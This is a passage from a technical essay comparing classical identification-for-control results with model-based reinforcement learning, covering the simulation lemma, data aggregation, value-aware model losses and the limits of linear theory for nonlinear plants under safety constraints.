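The closed-loop identity holds at every frequency, and control engineers add a stability condition to it. A discounted return is a single number that can be finite even when the loop is unstable. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with cost x² + 100u² and discount factor γ = 0.8, the best feedback gain is 0.08, and the state grows by 2 per cent per step. Without discounting, the best gain is 0.23, and the state shrinks by 13 per cent per step. Both gains assume a perfect model, so the instability comes from the objective. Recht introduces discounting as a mathematical convenience that also matches common practice in reinforcement learning.

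Discounting relaxes the conditions in the theorems too. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the return gap for deterministic dynamics when γL < 1, where L limits how fast two nearby states can move apart under the policy. With γ = 0.9, L can be as large as 1.11, whereas a stability argument of this type would need L < 1.

The worst-case versions of the lemma are also much looser than the nu-gap theorem. With rewards between 0 and 1, the original lemma bounds the part of the gap that comes from the dynamics by γε/(2(1 − γ)²), where ε is the largest summed difference between the true and predicted next-state probabilities. If γ = 0.99 and the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, ε is 0.02 and the bound is 99, while the maximum possible return is 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces the excess to a recursion that soon counts more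 than 100 per cent of the probability as misplaced. Tracking how much probability has drifted by each step lowers the bound in this example to about 50, which is still half the maximum return.

The lemma measures loss of performance but does not prove that a control loop is stable. In the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, the safety guarantees of model-based reinforcement learning come from added components, such as Lyapunov functions (energy-like functions used to prove stability) or filters that override unsafe actions.

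### Data from the policy that will run

Data recorded in the real environment under the policy π contain states in proportion to how often π visits them. An ordinary fit to these data therefore includes the first factor of the lemma without explicit weighting, just as a fit to closed-loop data includes S0. This benefit shrinks as the new policy moves away from π. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second simulation lemma, with one term for the model's error on its training data and another for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data.

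Such data can also be uninformative, for the same reason as in closed-loop identification without a test signal. If the policy always applies u = −kx to the plant x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), the data determine only a − bk. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves a corresponding result for latent models. It assumes linear latent dynamics with Gaussian noise and observations that are an invertible function of the latent state. Training then recovers the transitions for all states and actions if, among other conditions, the actions keep varying when the state is held fixed. When they hardly vary in some direction, errors in predicting the effect of untried actions can grow in inverse proportion to that variation.

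### Keeping the data from every policy

The alternating schemes of the 1990s refitted the model to data from the latest loop and could settle at a poor controller. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) proves a guarantee for a scheme that keeps the data from every loop. "Agnostic" means that the model class need not contain the plant.

They first analysed the simple approach of fitting one model to a batch of exploration data and optimising a policy in it. Their bound on the loss contains a factor for how much more often the learned policy visits some state and action than the exploration did. Nobody knows this factor in advance, and it can be arbitrarily large. An optimiser tends to make it large, because it exploits the model's errors in regions with few data. Their iterative algorithm, an extension of an earlier method called DAgger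 (Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Compute a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the current model.
2. Collect new transitions from the real system, half of them by running this policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights.
3. Add them to all the data collected so far.
4. Refit the model to the whole collection and return to step 1.

After N rounds, the user keeps the best policy of the sequence or picks one of them at random for each run. For any comparison policy π′, the theorem states that

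cost ≤ cost of π′ + optimisation error + c · H · (model error + regret).

Here c measures how well the exploration covers the states and actions that π′ visits, and H is γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of the one-step cost. The model error is the smallest error that any model in the class achieves on the combined data. The regret is the learner's average excess loss over the best single model in hindsight, and it tends to zero for suitable learning methods. The unknown factor from the batch analysis no longer appears, because a model that is wrong about the states and actions that its own policies visit now also fits its training data badly.

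A small example shows why old data help. Suppose a plant's output is u for inputs below 1 and 2u for inputs of 1 or more, the model is y = gu, and the target is 1.5. With g = 1, the designer applies 1.5 and gets 3. Refitting to that record alone gives g = 2, so the next input is 0.75 and the output is 0.75, which brings g back to 1. This cycle repeats forever, with a mean squared error of 1.41. If the designer keeps all the records, g settles at 1.5, the input approaches 1, and the output switches between values close to 1 and 2. The mean squared error is then 0.25, the lowest that any constant input can achieve.

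The theorem does not help when no model in the class predicts the data well, as in the fast design from the section on alternating schemes. There, the one-parameter controller with b = 1 produces inputs that are uncorrelated from one sample to the next, so an ordinary one-step fit returns b = 1 again. Fitting to data from white-noise exploration gives the same value. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm would therefore stay at a cost of 0.667, which is better than the prefiltered scheme but well above the minimum of 0.465.

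The constants are also large. With γ = 0.95 and one-step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost cannot exceed 20, while H is 380. The bound is then uninformative unless the model error, on a scale from 0 to 2, is below about 0.05/c. The guarantee also doesn't cover the last policy, which an engineer would normally install, unless the distribution of states visited by successive policies converges, and Ross and Bagnell do not guarantee that it will. Because the theorem assumes bounded costs, it applies only if a crash is assigned a finite cost.

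Ross and Bagnell tested their iterative algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, repeating each experiment 20 times. In the hovering task they sampled 100 transitions per round, in one case with a control delay that the linear model could not represent. The iterative method ended up performing well under all three exploration distributions they tried, whereas the batch method did so under only one in each hovering case. The iterative method also eventually hovered better than a controller computed from a linearisation of the true simulator, because large disturbances kept pushing the helicopter away from the point of linearisation. An older scheme by Abbeel and Ng, which used expert flights in the first round only, improved at first and then reached a plateau, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further exploration data. This plateau is the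 clearest evidence in their experiments that iterating can stall, though it does not show performance getting steadily worse.

They also tuned the controller without a model, by perturbing its parameters and comparing the costs, but 100 samples per round brought only small improvements. Policy-gradient methods of this kind are the counterpart of IFT. These methods estimate the slope of the achieved cost by correlating random perturbations with the resulting costs, which also works for nonlinear plants but usually takes more data.

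### Looking for the policy that exposes the model

Ross and Bagnell collect data from policies that perform well in the model. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) instead look for the policy with the largest gap between V and V̂, and train the model to reduce that gap. They treat this as a game between a model player and a policy player. Their first theorem resembles the one above. If the model player's regret vanishes, the average gap falls to a term set by the best model in the class. The version they state measures fit by log-likelihood, which includes the environment's own randomness. In a noisy environment with finitely many states, the bound therefore stays above zero even when the class contains the true dynamics.

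Searching all policies takes a lot of computation, so the paper replaces the reward with the model's one-step prediction error and trains a policy to collect as much of that error as possible in the real environment. The paper calls the two problems dual, but its theorem gives an upper bound, showing that the largest return gap is at most a constant times the most error any policy can collect. It also reports a proof that alternating between this search and refitting the model converges to an equilibrium. In experiments on simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

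A policy that seeks out the model's worst mistakes goes further than the experiment designs in the earlier sections, which also target control-relevant errors but limit input or output power. Such a policy is harmless in simulation, but on a real plant it could drive the system to untested conditions.

### Weighting the fit by value

The last factor in the lemma, V̂, is the one the designer can compute, so it can weight the fit as the prefilter does in classical identification. In 2020, Nathan Lambert and co-authors coined the term objective mismatch for the difference between what a world model's training optimises and what its user wants. According to *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026), they showed empirically that model accuracy and control performance can be poorly correlated.

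Several methods train the model with a weighted loss. Value-aware model learning penalises the error (P − P̂)V, so it ignores prediction errors that do not change the value. Gradient-aware model learning gives more weight to states and actions where the policy gradient is large. VaGraM (value-gradient weighted model learning) rescales the prediction error by the gradient of the current value estimate.

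The toy case from the section on the fitting criterion also applies here, with two state variables in place of the two frequencies. Their true gains are 2 and 0.5, and the model has a single gain g for both. Suppose the value rises by 1 per unit of the first variable and by 3 per unit of the second. Weighting the squared errors by the squared slopes, 1 and 9, gives g = 0.65, as before. A value-aware loss multiplies each error by its slope and adds the results before squaring, which gives g = 0.875. For a unit input, the model then underestimates the first variable by 1.125 and overestimates the second by 0.375, and the effects on the value cancel exactly.

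This second model computes the return exactly. But it predicts that the first variable reaches 0.875 when it reaches 2 in the real system, so if that variable must stay below 1, the model misses the violation. The loss would reflect this error only if the value function included the limit.

The benefit is easiest to see when much of the environment is irrelevant. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A model trained on likelihood uses capacity to model the static, while a model that omits the television still gives the correct value for every policy. Restricted-complexity models in control likewise leave out dynamics that don't matter for the control task.

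These losses have the same circularity as the identification-for-control schemes of the 1990s. The weight depends on V̂, which depends on the model and the policy, and both change during training. The earlier argument that an alternating scheme can stop without minimizing the achieved cost does not assume linearity, so it also applies to world models whose training alternates with policy updates. Aggregating the data makes each update smaller but does not make the fitting loss equal to the achieved cost.

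### Smart Predict-Then-Control

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Smart Predict-Then-Control*, start from the classical problem, citing the 2005 surveys by Gevers and Hjalmarsson. They first fit a model by one-step prediction and keep the residuals as samples of the disturbance. For each set of model parameters θ, they compute the control sequence U(θ) with the lowest average cost under those disturbances. They then adjust θ by gradient descent on a loss that depends on U(θ), so the gradient accounts for how the controls change with the model.

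The test was a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a 24-second path in wind. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Method | One-step squared error | Tracking error (m) | Closed-loop cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with the prediction-error model | 0.0015 | 0.199 | 28.7 |
| Prediction loss plus a control penalty | 0.0021 | 0.376 | 35.4 |
| Training through a differentiable controller | 0.0028 | 0.084 | 19.2 |
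| Smart Predict-Then-Control, fixed reference model | 0.0024 | 0.073 | 18.1 |
| Smart Predict-Then-Control, updated reference model | 0.0026 | 0.060 | 16.5 |

The most accurate predictor ranked fourth in tracking. The best variant cut the tracking error by 70 per cent and the cost by 42 per cent, although its one-step error was 1.7 times as large. The penalty method was worse than the plain fit on all three measures, so adding a control term to the loss is not enough.

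This comparison overstates what the new loss achieves, because both variants also received a preview of the estimated wind. Li and colleagues do not describe a preview for the baseline, and a preview alone could remove much of the tracking error. Training through the controller, for which they mention no preview, still cut the error by more than half relative to the baseline. That result is cleaner evidence that a worse predictor can give better control, although the method tunes the controller as well as the model.

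The loss itself also raises doubts. As printed, it is

2F(U(θ), θ) − F(U(θ), θref),

where F(U, θ) is the average cost of the controls U under model θ, and θref is a fixed reference model. The minus sign rewards controls that are expensive under the reference model. Take a single step x₁ = θx₀ + u with x₀ = 1, cost x₁² + u², no disturbance and θref = 1, the true value. The model θ leads to u = −θ/2, and the loss works out as θ²/2 + θ − 1, which is lowest at θ = −1. The resulting control pushes the wrong way and costs 2.5, against 0.5 for the true model and 1 for no control at all. Gradient descent from the correct model would head straight for this point.

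Li and colleagues prove that the descent converges, but this doesn't guarantee that the limit is good. They describe the loss as heuristic, and their condition for improvement on the real system contains a constant that nobody can compute from data alone. The experiments may have used a different form of the loss, or most of the gain may come from the preview.

### Who cites the control literature

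Recht wrote in 2018 that the reinforcement learning and control communities remained "practically disjoint", and the citations mostly support this. Ross and Bagnell cite Ljung's textbook and credit iterative refitting to control practice and to two robotics papers, from 1997 and 2005. They also write that existing methods with good guarantees must assume that the model class contains the real system. The guarantees did require this assumption, but the identification-for-control schemes of the 1990s were designed for model classes that did not contain the real system.

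Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) make the connection in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, citing Gevers, Hjalmarsson and Lambert together for the point that model errors matter through their effect on control. They apply this point before training a reinforcement learning agent by simulating two predictive controllers, one with the available model and one that is also given every future disturbance. If the second performs hardly better, the model is good enough and training would gain little. If it performs much better, a statistical test checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern that an agent could learn. On their benchmarks, this screening was up to 21 times faster than trying reinforcement learning. A survey by Sivaranjani and colleagues also cites Gevers, and it places identification for control and physics-informed machine learning in two separate lines of research that it tries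 to join.

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, a survey, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that researchers who build world models from video had met objective mismatch again without adopting the existing remedies. They trace the problem to model-based reinforcement learning, which arrived at it about three decades after Skelton's examples. *World Models* (2026), another survey, still lists it as an open challenge for which "a general solution remains elusive". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) presents system identification as the classical relative of world models, but says that it learns to predict while reinforcement learning optimises decisions, a division that identification for control does not fit.

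### Result by result

In the table, "theorem" means that a proof exists under the stated conditions, and "analogy" means that the same idea appears without a proof that it has the same effect.

| Classical result | Counterpart for learned models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity for the gap between achieved and designed loops | Simulation lemma | Theorem, from the same algebra |
| Closed-loop data supply the weight S0 | Data from the current policy supply the real state distribution | Theorem for a fixed policy |
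| Alternating schemes can settle at a poor controller | Refitting on aggregated data, with a guarantee for the best policy in the sequence | Theorem, if the costs are bounded and some model fits well |
| Closed-loop identification needs a test signal | Actions must vary when the state is held fixed | Theorem for linear Gaussian latent dynamics |
| Experiments designed for the controller | Task-optimal exploration | Theorem for smooth models of known form |
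| Prefilter computed from the controller | Value-aware and value-gradient losses | Exact weight for a fixed policy, analogy once the policy changes |
| Multi-step prediction criteria | Multi-step losses for world models | Theorem for linear models, analogy for neural networks |
| Small models that omit what the loop does not need | Models that are correct only for the value function | Analogy |
| IFT | Policy gradients | Theorem, since both can give unbiased slopes |
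| Nu-gap and stability margin | Bounds on the return gap | Missing, because a small return gap does not imply stability |

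## What linear theory leaves open for learned models under safety constraints

Most of the proofs behind the previous section's table assume linear dynamics, a model of known form or bounded costs. Robots and chemical reactors rarely fit those assumptions, and their operators usually care about keeping every trajectory within hard limits, such as a maximum temperature.

### A stable fit to a plant that can diverge

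Take the plant

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5x(t)³ + u(t).

Without input, the state shrinks to zero from any starting point between −1 and 1, and grows without limit from any point outside that range. Suppose an engineer fits the linear model x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) to noise-free data in which the states are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. Least squares gives a = 0.527, so the model is stable. Its largest one-step error on the data is 0.0054, and it explains 99.95 per cent of the variation that the input does not cause.

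| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no input | 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Plant, no input | 1.1 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 2.46 | 8.7 | 330 |

No weighting of these data gives a linear model that predicts the divergence. The fitted slope is a weighted average of 0.5 + 0.5x² over the samples, so it stays between 0.5 and 0.545 whatever weights the engineer chooses. A prefilter does not help either, because a linear model's stability does not depend on the size of the state, while this plant's does. Data spread evenly up to |x| = 1 would still give a stable model, with a slope of 0.8.

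### Where the classical arguments use linearity

The bias integral requires the model error to be a filter whose gain at each frequency does not depend on the size of the signal. In the cubic plant, the effective slope for a sine wave of amplitude A in the state is 0.5 + 0.375A², which is 0.53 for A = 0.3 and 0.88 for A = 1. The sine wave also produces a component at three times its frequency. The input spectrum alone therefore does not determine the fit.

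Ljung (2001), in *Estimating Linear Time-Invariant Models of Nonlinear Time-Varying Systems*, showed that part of Parseval's argument still holds for such systems. With unlimited data, a linear fit converges to the minimum of the same integral as before, but with G0 replaced by a "second order equivalent", a linear system that explains the spectra of the recorded input and output as well as the true system does. This equivalent depends on the input, and Ljung warns that the equivalent for one input may be useless for another. A prefilter still distributes the error over frequency, but a new controller changes the input and therefore the system that the model approximates.

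Parameter ellipsoids fail because they assume the model structure contains the plant. Ljung simulated a long, thin rigid body rotating around a fixed point, with a torque as input and the angular velocity around one axis as output. If the torque acts slightly off that axis, the motion is nonlinear. He fitted third-order linear models to 10,000 samples from each of two experiments.

| Angle between torque and output axis | One-step prediction, variation explained | Simulation, variation explained |
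|---|---|---|
| 0.003 radians | 100% | 99.39% |
| 0.1 radians | 99.97% | 0.13% |

Both models passed the standard residual tests and had narrow confidence bands. The fit treats the nonlinear motion as noise, and with more data the bands shrink to zero around a model that cannot simulate the plant. The same happens in the cubic example. With measurement noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 1,000 samples, the 95 per cent interval for the slope is 0.527 ± 0.004, which excludes the plant's true slope at zero, 0.5.

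Several classical methods also need superposition, meaning that the effects of two inputs add up. Indirect closed-loop identification uses it to separate the test signal from the disturbance, and IFT uses it to measure a gradient. In the cubic plant, a constant input of 0.1 moves the state from 0 to 0.21, where it settles. With twice that input, the linear model predicts 0.42, but the real state never settles. It rises by about 0.01 per step for a while, as if it were settling, then passes 1 after 35 steps and diverges.

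The variance formula, roughly (n/N)·Φv/Φu, scales with the number of parameters, n. If the engineer corrects the model's structure by adding x³, the prediction variance averaged over the data is 2/N times the noise variance, as the parameter count suggests. At the boundary, x = 1, it is about 27,000 times larger. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.0005 inside the data and 0.07 at the boundary, where accuracy matters. For a neural network, the number of weights is an even poorer guide to this error, since the data may leave many of them undetermined.

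Much of the newer theory assumes that the engineer measures the full state. This isn't necessary for an observable linear plant, because a short window of past inputs and outputs determines its state. Schoellig and colleagues describe learning from outputs alone as particularly challenging in the nonlinear case, and relate it to latent-space modelling. A latent world model must also convert its state back into the physical quantity to which the safety limit applies. If this conversion is accurate to 2 cm, the planner must stay an extra 2 cm away from obstacles, in addition to any margin for errors in the dynamics.

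### Distances between nonlinear plants

The linear nu-gap compares transfer functions, which nonlinear plants do not have. Georgiou and Smith (1996), in *Robustness analysis of nonlinear feedback systems*, compare input-output trajectories instead. French and Bian, in *A biased approach to nonlinear robust stability and performance with applications*, give the definition of the resulting nonlinear gap, which amounts to the following steps:

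1. Collect all pairs of bounded inputs and outputs that the model P can produce.
2. Choose a causal rule that turns each pair into one that the plant P1 can produce.
3. Find the largest change the rule makes, relative to the size of the original pair.
4. Take the smallest such value over all rules.

As in the linear case, the stability margin is the inverse of the loop's largest gain from disturbances. A controller also stabilises the plant if its margin on the model exceeds the gap between model and plant. For linear systems, the nonlinear gap equals the ordinary gap metric when the latter is below 1.

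Unlike in the linear case, the margin can depend on the size of the disturbances, so Georgiou and Smith also developed a regional version for bounded signals. The cubic plant needs this version. If the input and the disturbance together never exceed 0.192, a state that starts at zero stays within 0.58, but a constant push slightly above 0.192 drives it to infinity. Feedback with a fixed gain moves this boundary, but no such gain stabilises the plant from every state, because the cubic term exceeds any linear correction when the state is large enough. With u = −0.527x, for example, the designed loop returns to zero in one step from any state, while the achieved loop returns only from |x| below 1.43.

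French and Bian found that this theory can also assign a margin of zero to a loop that is in fact robust. Their example is an adaptive controller for the unstable plant dy/dt = θy + u, whose gain grows with the accumulated square of the output. However small the disturbance, the output has to grow to a certain size before the gain is high enough to stop it, so the ratio of response to disturbance is unbounded and the formula gives a margin of zero. The problem affects any controller that keeps learning while it runs. They repair it by allowing a constant term in the definition of stability. They also show that optimising nominal performance is equivalent to maximising the stability margin for linear plants but not for nonlinear ones.

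The nu-gap's winding-number condition has no obvious nonlinear equivalent either. James, Smith and Vinnicombe's *Gap Metrics, Representations, and Nonlinear Robust Stability* compares several alternative definitions of the gap and nu-gap and their stability margins. The longer *GAP metrics, representations, and nonlinear robust stability* (2005) also covers controller design for plants whose input enters linearly, as in the cubic example.

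Griggs, Lanzon and Anderson noted in a 2004 conference paper that nobody had been able to calculate the nonlinear versions of these distances analytically for general classes of systems. The distances are even harder to compute for a learned model, because the definition covers every trajectory of the real plant and an experiment supplies only a few.

### Linear approximations and finite data

An engineer who keeps a linear model can at least choose inputs that make it meaningful. Consider a static plant, y(t) = u(t)³, with a Gaussian input of variance σ². The best linear approximation is y = 3σ²u, which is also static, though its gain depends on the input variance. With many other inputs that vary smoothly in time, the best linear approximation would have memory that the plant lacks. *Linear approximations of nonlinear FIR systems for separable input processes* (2005), by Enqvist and Ljung,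 shows that the linear approximation of a plant with finite memory is a finite impulse response model if and only if the input is separable, which roughly means that the best guess of one input value from others is a linear function of them. Gaussian signals have this property.

The alternative is to linearise the plant by taking its slope at one operating point. *LTI modelling of NFIR systems* finds linearisation especially vulnerable to very small local nonlinearities. A valve that does not respond to commands below 1 per cent of its range has a slope of zero at the origin, while a least-squares fit over the whole range gives about 0.985. Least squares largely avoids the problem, but the choice of input matters more than in linear theory.

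That choice is also harder. The convex methods of linear theory describe an experiment by its input spectrum alone. In the cubic example, the information about the cubic coefficient grows with the sixth power of the state's amplitude, so the spectrum is not enough. Gevers, Caenepeel and Schoukens call input design for nonlinear systems a difficult and largely open field. They report that for nonlinear models with finite memory, the computation becomes intractable as the memory grows, and that one remedy is to restrict the input to a few levels. Even three levels and a memory of ten samples give 59,049 possible input patterns.

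If the form of the nonlinearity is known, random inputs can be enough. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, consider plants of the form

x(t+1) = Θφ(x(t), u(t)) + w(t),

where φ is a known list of nonlinear functions and Θ contains the unknown coefficients. They prove that the least-squares error falls as 1/√T with T samples, the same rate as for linear plants. The theorem assumes that

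- the full state is measured,
- the functions in φ are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point,
- the noise and the random inputs are bounded and not purely discrete, and
- the plant stays stable under inputs and noise of that size.

Analyticity matters because a real-analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. The term x³ is small for |x| below 0.3 but still affects the data. A term such as max(0, |x| − 0.5) is exactly zero there, so no amount of data from that range can determine its coefficient. Musavi and colleagues give counterexamples showing that even infinite differentiability may not be enough.

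The theorem covers the cubic plant if x³ is on the list and the disturbances stay below about 0.19. The engineer can then learn from safe data that the plant diverges beyond 1. But the constants are large. Estimating the cubic coefficient to within 0.25 with 95 per cent probability, from states within ±0.3 and noise of 0.01, takes about 370 samples by the usual large-sample formula but more than 20 million by the theorem's bound, even if its unknown constants take their most favourable values.

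The result also extends to plants that need a stabilising controller, with random perturbations added to the controller's commands. But the controller must be real-analytic, and a constrained MPC law usually isn't, because it has kinks where limits become active. The theorem also covers neural networks whose hidden layers use GELU, a smooth activation function, if only the last layer is adapted. The guarantee still requires that some choice of last-layer weights reproduces the plant exactly.

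### From average cost to limits on every trajectory

A controller can have a small average cost and still violate a limit often, as the MPC example in the section on multi-step criteria showed. The simulation lemma has the same weakness because it bounds the error in average return. If one run in a thousand ends in a crash with a penalty of 1, the average return changes by only 0.001.

In the cubic plant, an MPC controller with the linear model and a one-step horizon chooses u = r − 0.527x to reach the target r. With r = 0.5 and a state limit of 0.55, the model predicts no violation, but the real state settles at 0.58. With r = 0.6, the real state passes 1 after ten steps and diverges, even though the controller measures the state and replans at every step. The offset correction used in industry would prevent the divergence, but the state would peak at 0.69 before settling at 0.6. Feedback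 can therefore still keep the plant stable despite model error, but it is much less effective at keeping the state within the limit.

The risk of violating a probabilistic limit accumulates over a run. If each step satisfies the limit with 95 per cent probability, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is 0.6 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for the whole run, each step needs about 99.95 per cent. For Gaussian errors, this doubles the safety margin from 1.64 to 3.29 standard deviations, and that far out, the shape of the distribution's tail matters more than its variance.

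### Sets that contain the model error

Robust MPC replaces the average error with a bound that holds everywhere in the allowed range. The planner uses the linear model, and a feedback term corrects deviations from the plan. If the error is at most w at every step, the real state stays within w of the plan, so the planner must keep the plan at least w away from the limit.

The difficulty is obtaining w. The largest error on the cubic plant's data is 0.0054, but the error grows outside the range of the data. To extend the bound there, the engineer needs an assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant for the error. The table shows the best case, in which the engineer knows the smallest valid constant for each range.

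| Limit on \|x\| | Largest true error | Bound from the data and the Lipschitz constant | Range left for the plan | Range left if the true error were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.153 | 0.289 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.340 | 0.718 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

A limit of 0.9 restricts the plan to a smaller range than the data already cover. The engineer would do better to set a stricter limit than the plant needs, and would have to collect data further out to use more of the range.

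The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of state variables. Suppose each variable ranges over one unit, and the bound is tight enough only if every cell with sides of 0.2 contains a sample. One variable then requires at least 5 samples, four require 625, and the 21 variables of the simulated helicopter in the previous section require about 5 × 10¹⁴. Physical knowledge can reduce this number by ruling out the many cells that are unreachable or irrelevant, but little such knowledge is available for a latent state with hundreds of dimensions.

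The way the sets are represented also adds conservatism. Boxes, which have one interval per variable, require the least computation. If the dynamics rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, the true set of possible states keeps its size, but a calculation that encloses the rotated box in a new box at each step produces one 32 times as wide after ten steps.

Reachset-conformant identification, as Schulte and colleagues describe it, starts with a model and uses recorded trajectories to find sets of initial states, inputs and disturbances. At each step, the reachable set, meaning all outputs the model can produce from those sets, must contain every measured output.

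For one-step predictions on the noise-free cubic data, the least-squares slope of 0.527 needs a disturbance interval of ±0.0054, while a slope of 0.534 needs only ±0.0034. Minimizing squared error therefore does not give the tightest disturbance set, and the fitting criterion should again depend on how the model will be used. Even a poor model can conform to the data if the disturbance set is large enough (a slope of 0.3 would need ±0.074), so the size of the set measures how well the model suits a controller that must allow for every disturbance in it.

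The method guarantees conformance only with the recorded trajectories. From x = 1.1, the conformant model with a slope of 0.527 predicts a next state between 0.57 and 0.59, but the true next state is 1.22. A single faulty measurement can also make the sets too large, because they must grow to include it. An outlier of 0.05 would widen the disturbance interval about tenfold.

Set-membership estimation, a related approach, keeps every parameter value consistent with the data and a known bound on the noise. If the bound and the model structure are correct, then unlike a confidence ellipsoid, this set contains the true parameters for any amount of data. If the noise bound is too small, the set may exclude the true parameters or become empty. Musavi and colleagues prove convergence rates for this method.

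### What learned models offer under constraints

In their overview, Schoellig and colleagues also record how each family of learned models represents its error. They list only representative examples of guarantees, so a result missing from the list may still exist.

| Model | Description of the error | Guarantees listed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in known functions, with a probability distribution over the coefficients | Distribution of the prediction | Constraint satisfaction with a stated probability or worst-case bounds, but overconfident if the functions are wrong |
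| Gaussian process, a distribution over whole functions | Distribution of the prediction | Constraint satisfaction with a stated probability, stability, and worst-case safety from confidence regions |
| Neural network | Bounds from properties such as Lipschitz constants, or approximate Bayesian estimates | Stability |
| World model in reinforcement learning | Often the disagreement within an ensemble of networks | Safety through added Lyapunov or barrier functions, safety filters, or soft constraints |

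The first row describes the cubic example, where the linear model is overconfident because it omits the x³ term. A Gaussian process usually does better there because its uncertainty grows away from the data. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a function the engineer chooses to specify how similar the plant's behaviour is at any two states. If the kernel is too smooth, the Gaussian process is overconfident too.

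Soft constraints allow violations but limit their average amount. A budget of 0.1 violations per episode allows one violation in every tenth episode, or ten violations in every hundredth episode. Safety filters also need a model. A filter that used the linear fit to the cubic plant would accept any state, because the state of that linear model returns to zero from any starting point.

Collecting the data can also violate the limits. *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification* (Xie and Bemporad, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses each input while the experiment runs, for neural networks and other models. It scores inputs higher if they lead to uncertain predictions or unfamiliar situations, and it updates the model after every sample. On several simulated benchmarks, it needed fewer samples than random excitation. Input limits are strict, but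 a predicted output violation only lowers an input's score, so the algorithm may still choose an input predicted to break an output limit if the information is valuable enough. A refined version adds a margin for the model's uncertainty but caps it at a third of the allowed output range. Xie and Bemporad chose soft output limits to avoid excessive caution early on, when the model is most uncertain, but that is also when a fragile plant most needs caution.

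### Whether the classical rules carry over

Sivaranjani and colleagues argue that the classical lessons transfer, and that "'vanilla' machine learning algorithms will not do" for control unless they have built-in properties such as dissipativity. The older rules also have clear equivalents. Robust MPC needs an accurate model near the constraint limits, much as a linear loop needs one near crossover. In the cubic example, data up to |x| = 0.9 determine the coefficient of x³ as well as 729 times as many samples up to |x| = 0.3, so an experiment designed for control would go close to the limit.

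The opposing view is that these rules worked because linear theory let an engineer predict a loop's response to a large signal from its response to a small test signal. In a linear loop just past its stability limit, oscillations grow slowly and leave time to intervene. In the cubic plant, however, the distance from the boundary doubles at every step just outside |x| = 1. Experiments near the limit are the most informative and the most dangerous. The classical measure of an experiment's cost, signal power, does not capture this danger.

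The rule from linear theory that carries over best is to extend the operating range in small steps and check the model each time, as in the windsurfer scheme. At x = 0.6 with no input, the linear model of the cubic plant predicts a next state of 0.316, but the plant reaches 0.408. This error is 17 times the largest one in the original data, and the state is still well inside the safe range. The warning comes early because the nonlinearity grows gradually. If a plant is linear up to 0.95 and changes abruptly there, every earlier check succeeds and gives no warning. A gripper losing its hold on an object and a tyre starting to slide are both close to this case.
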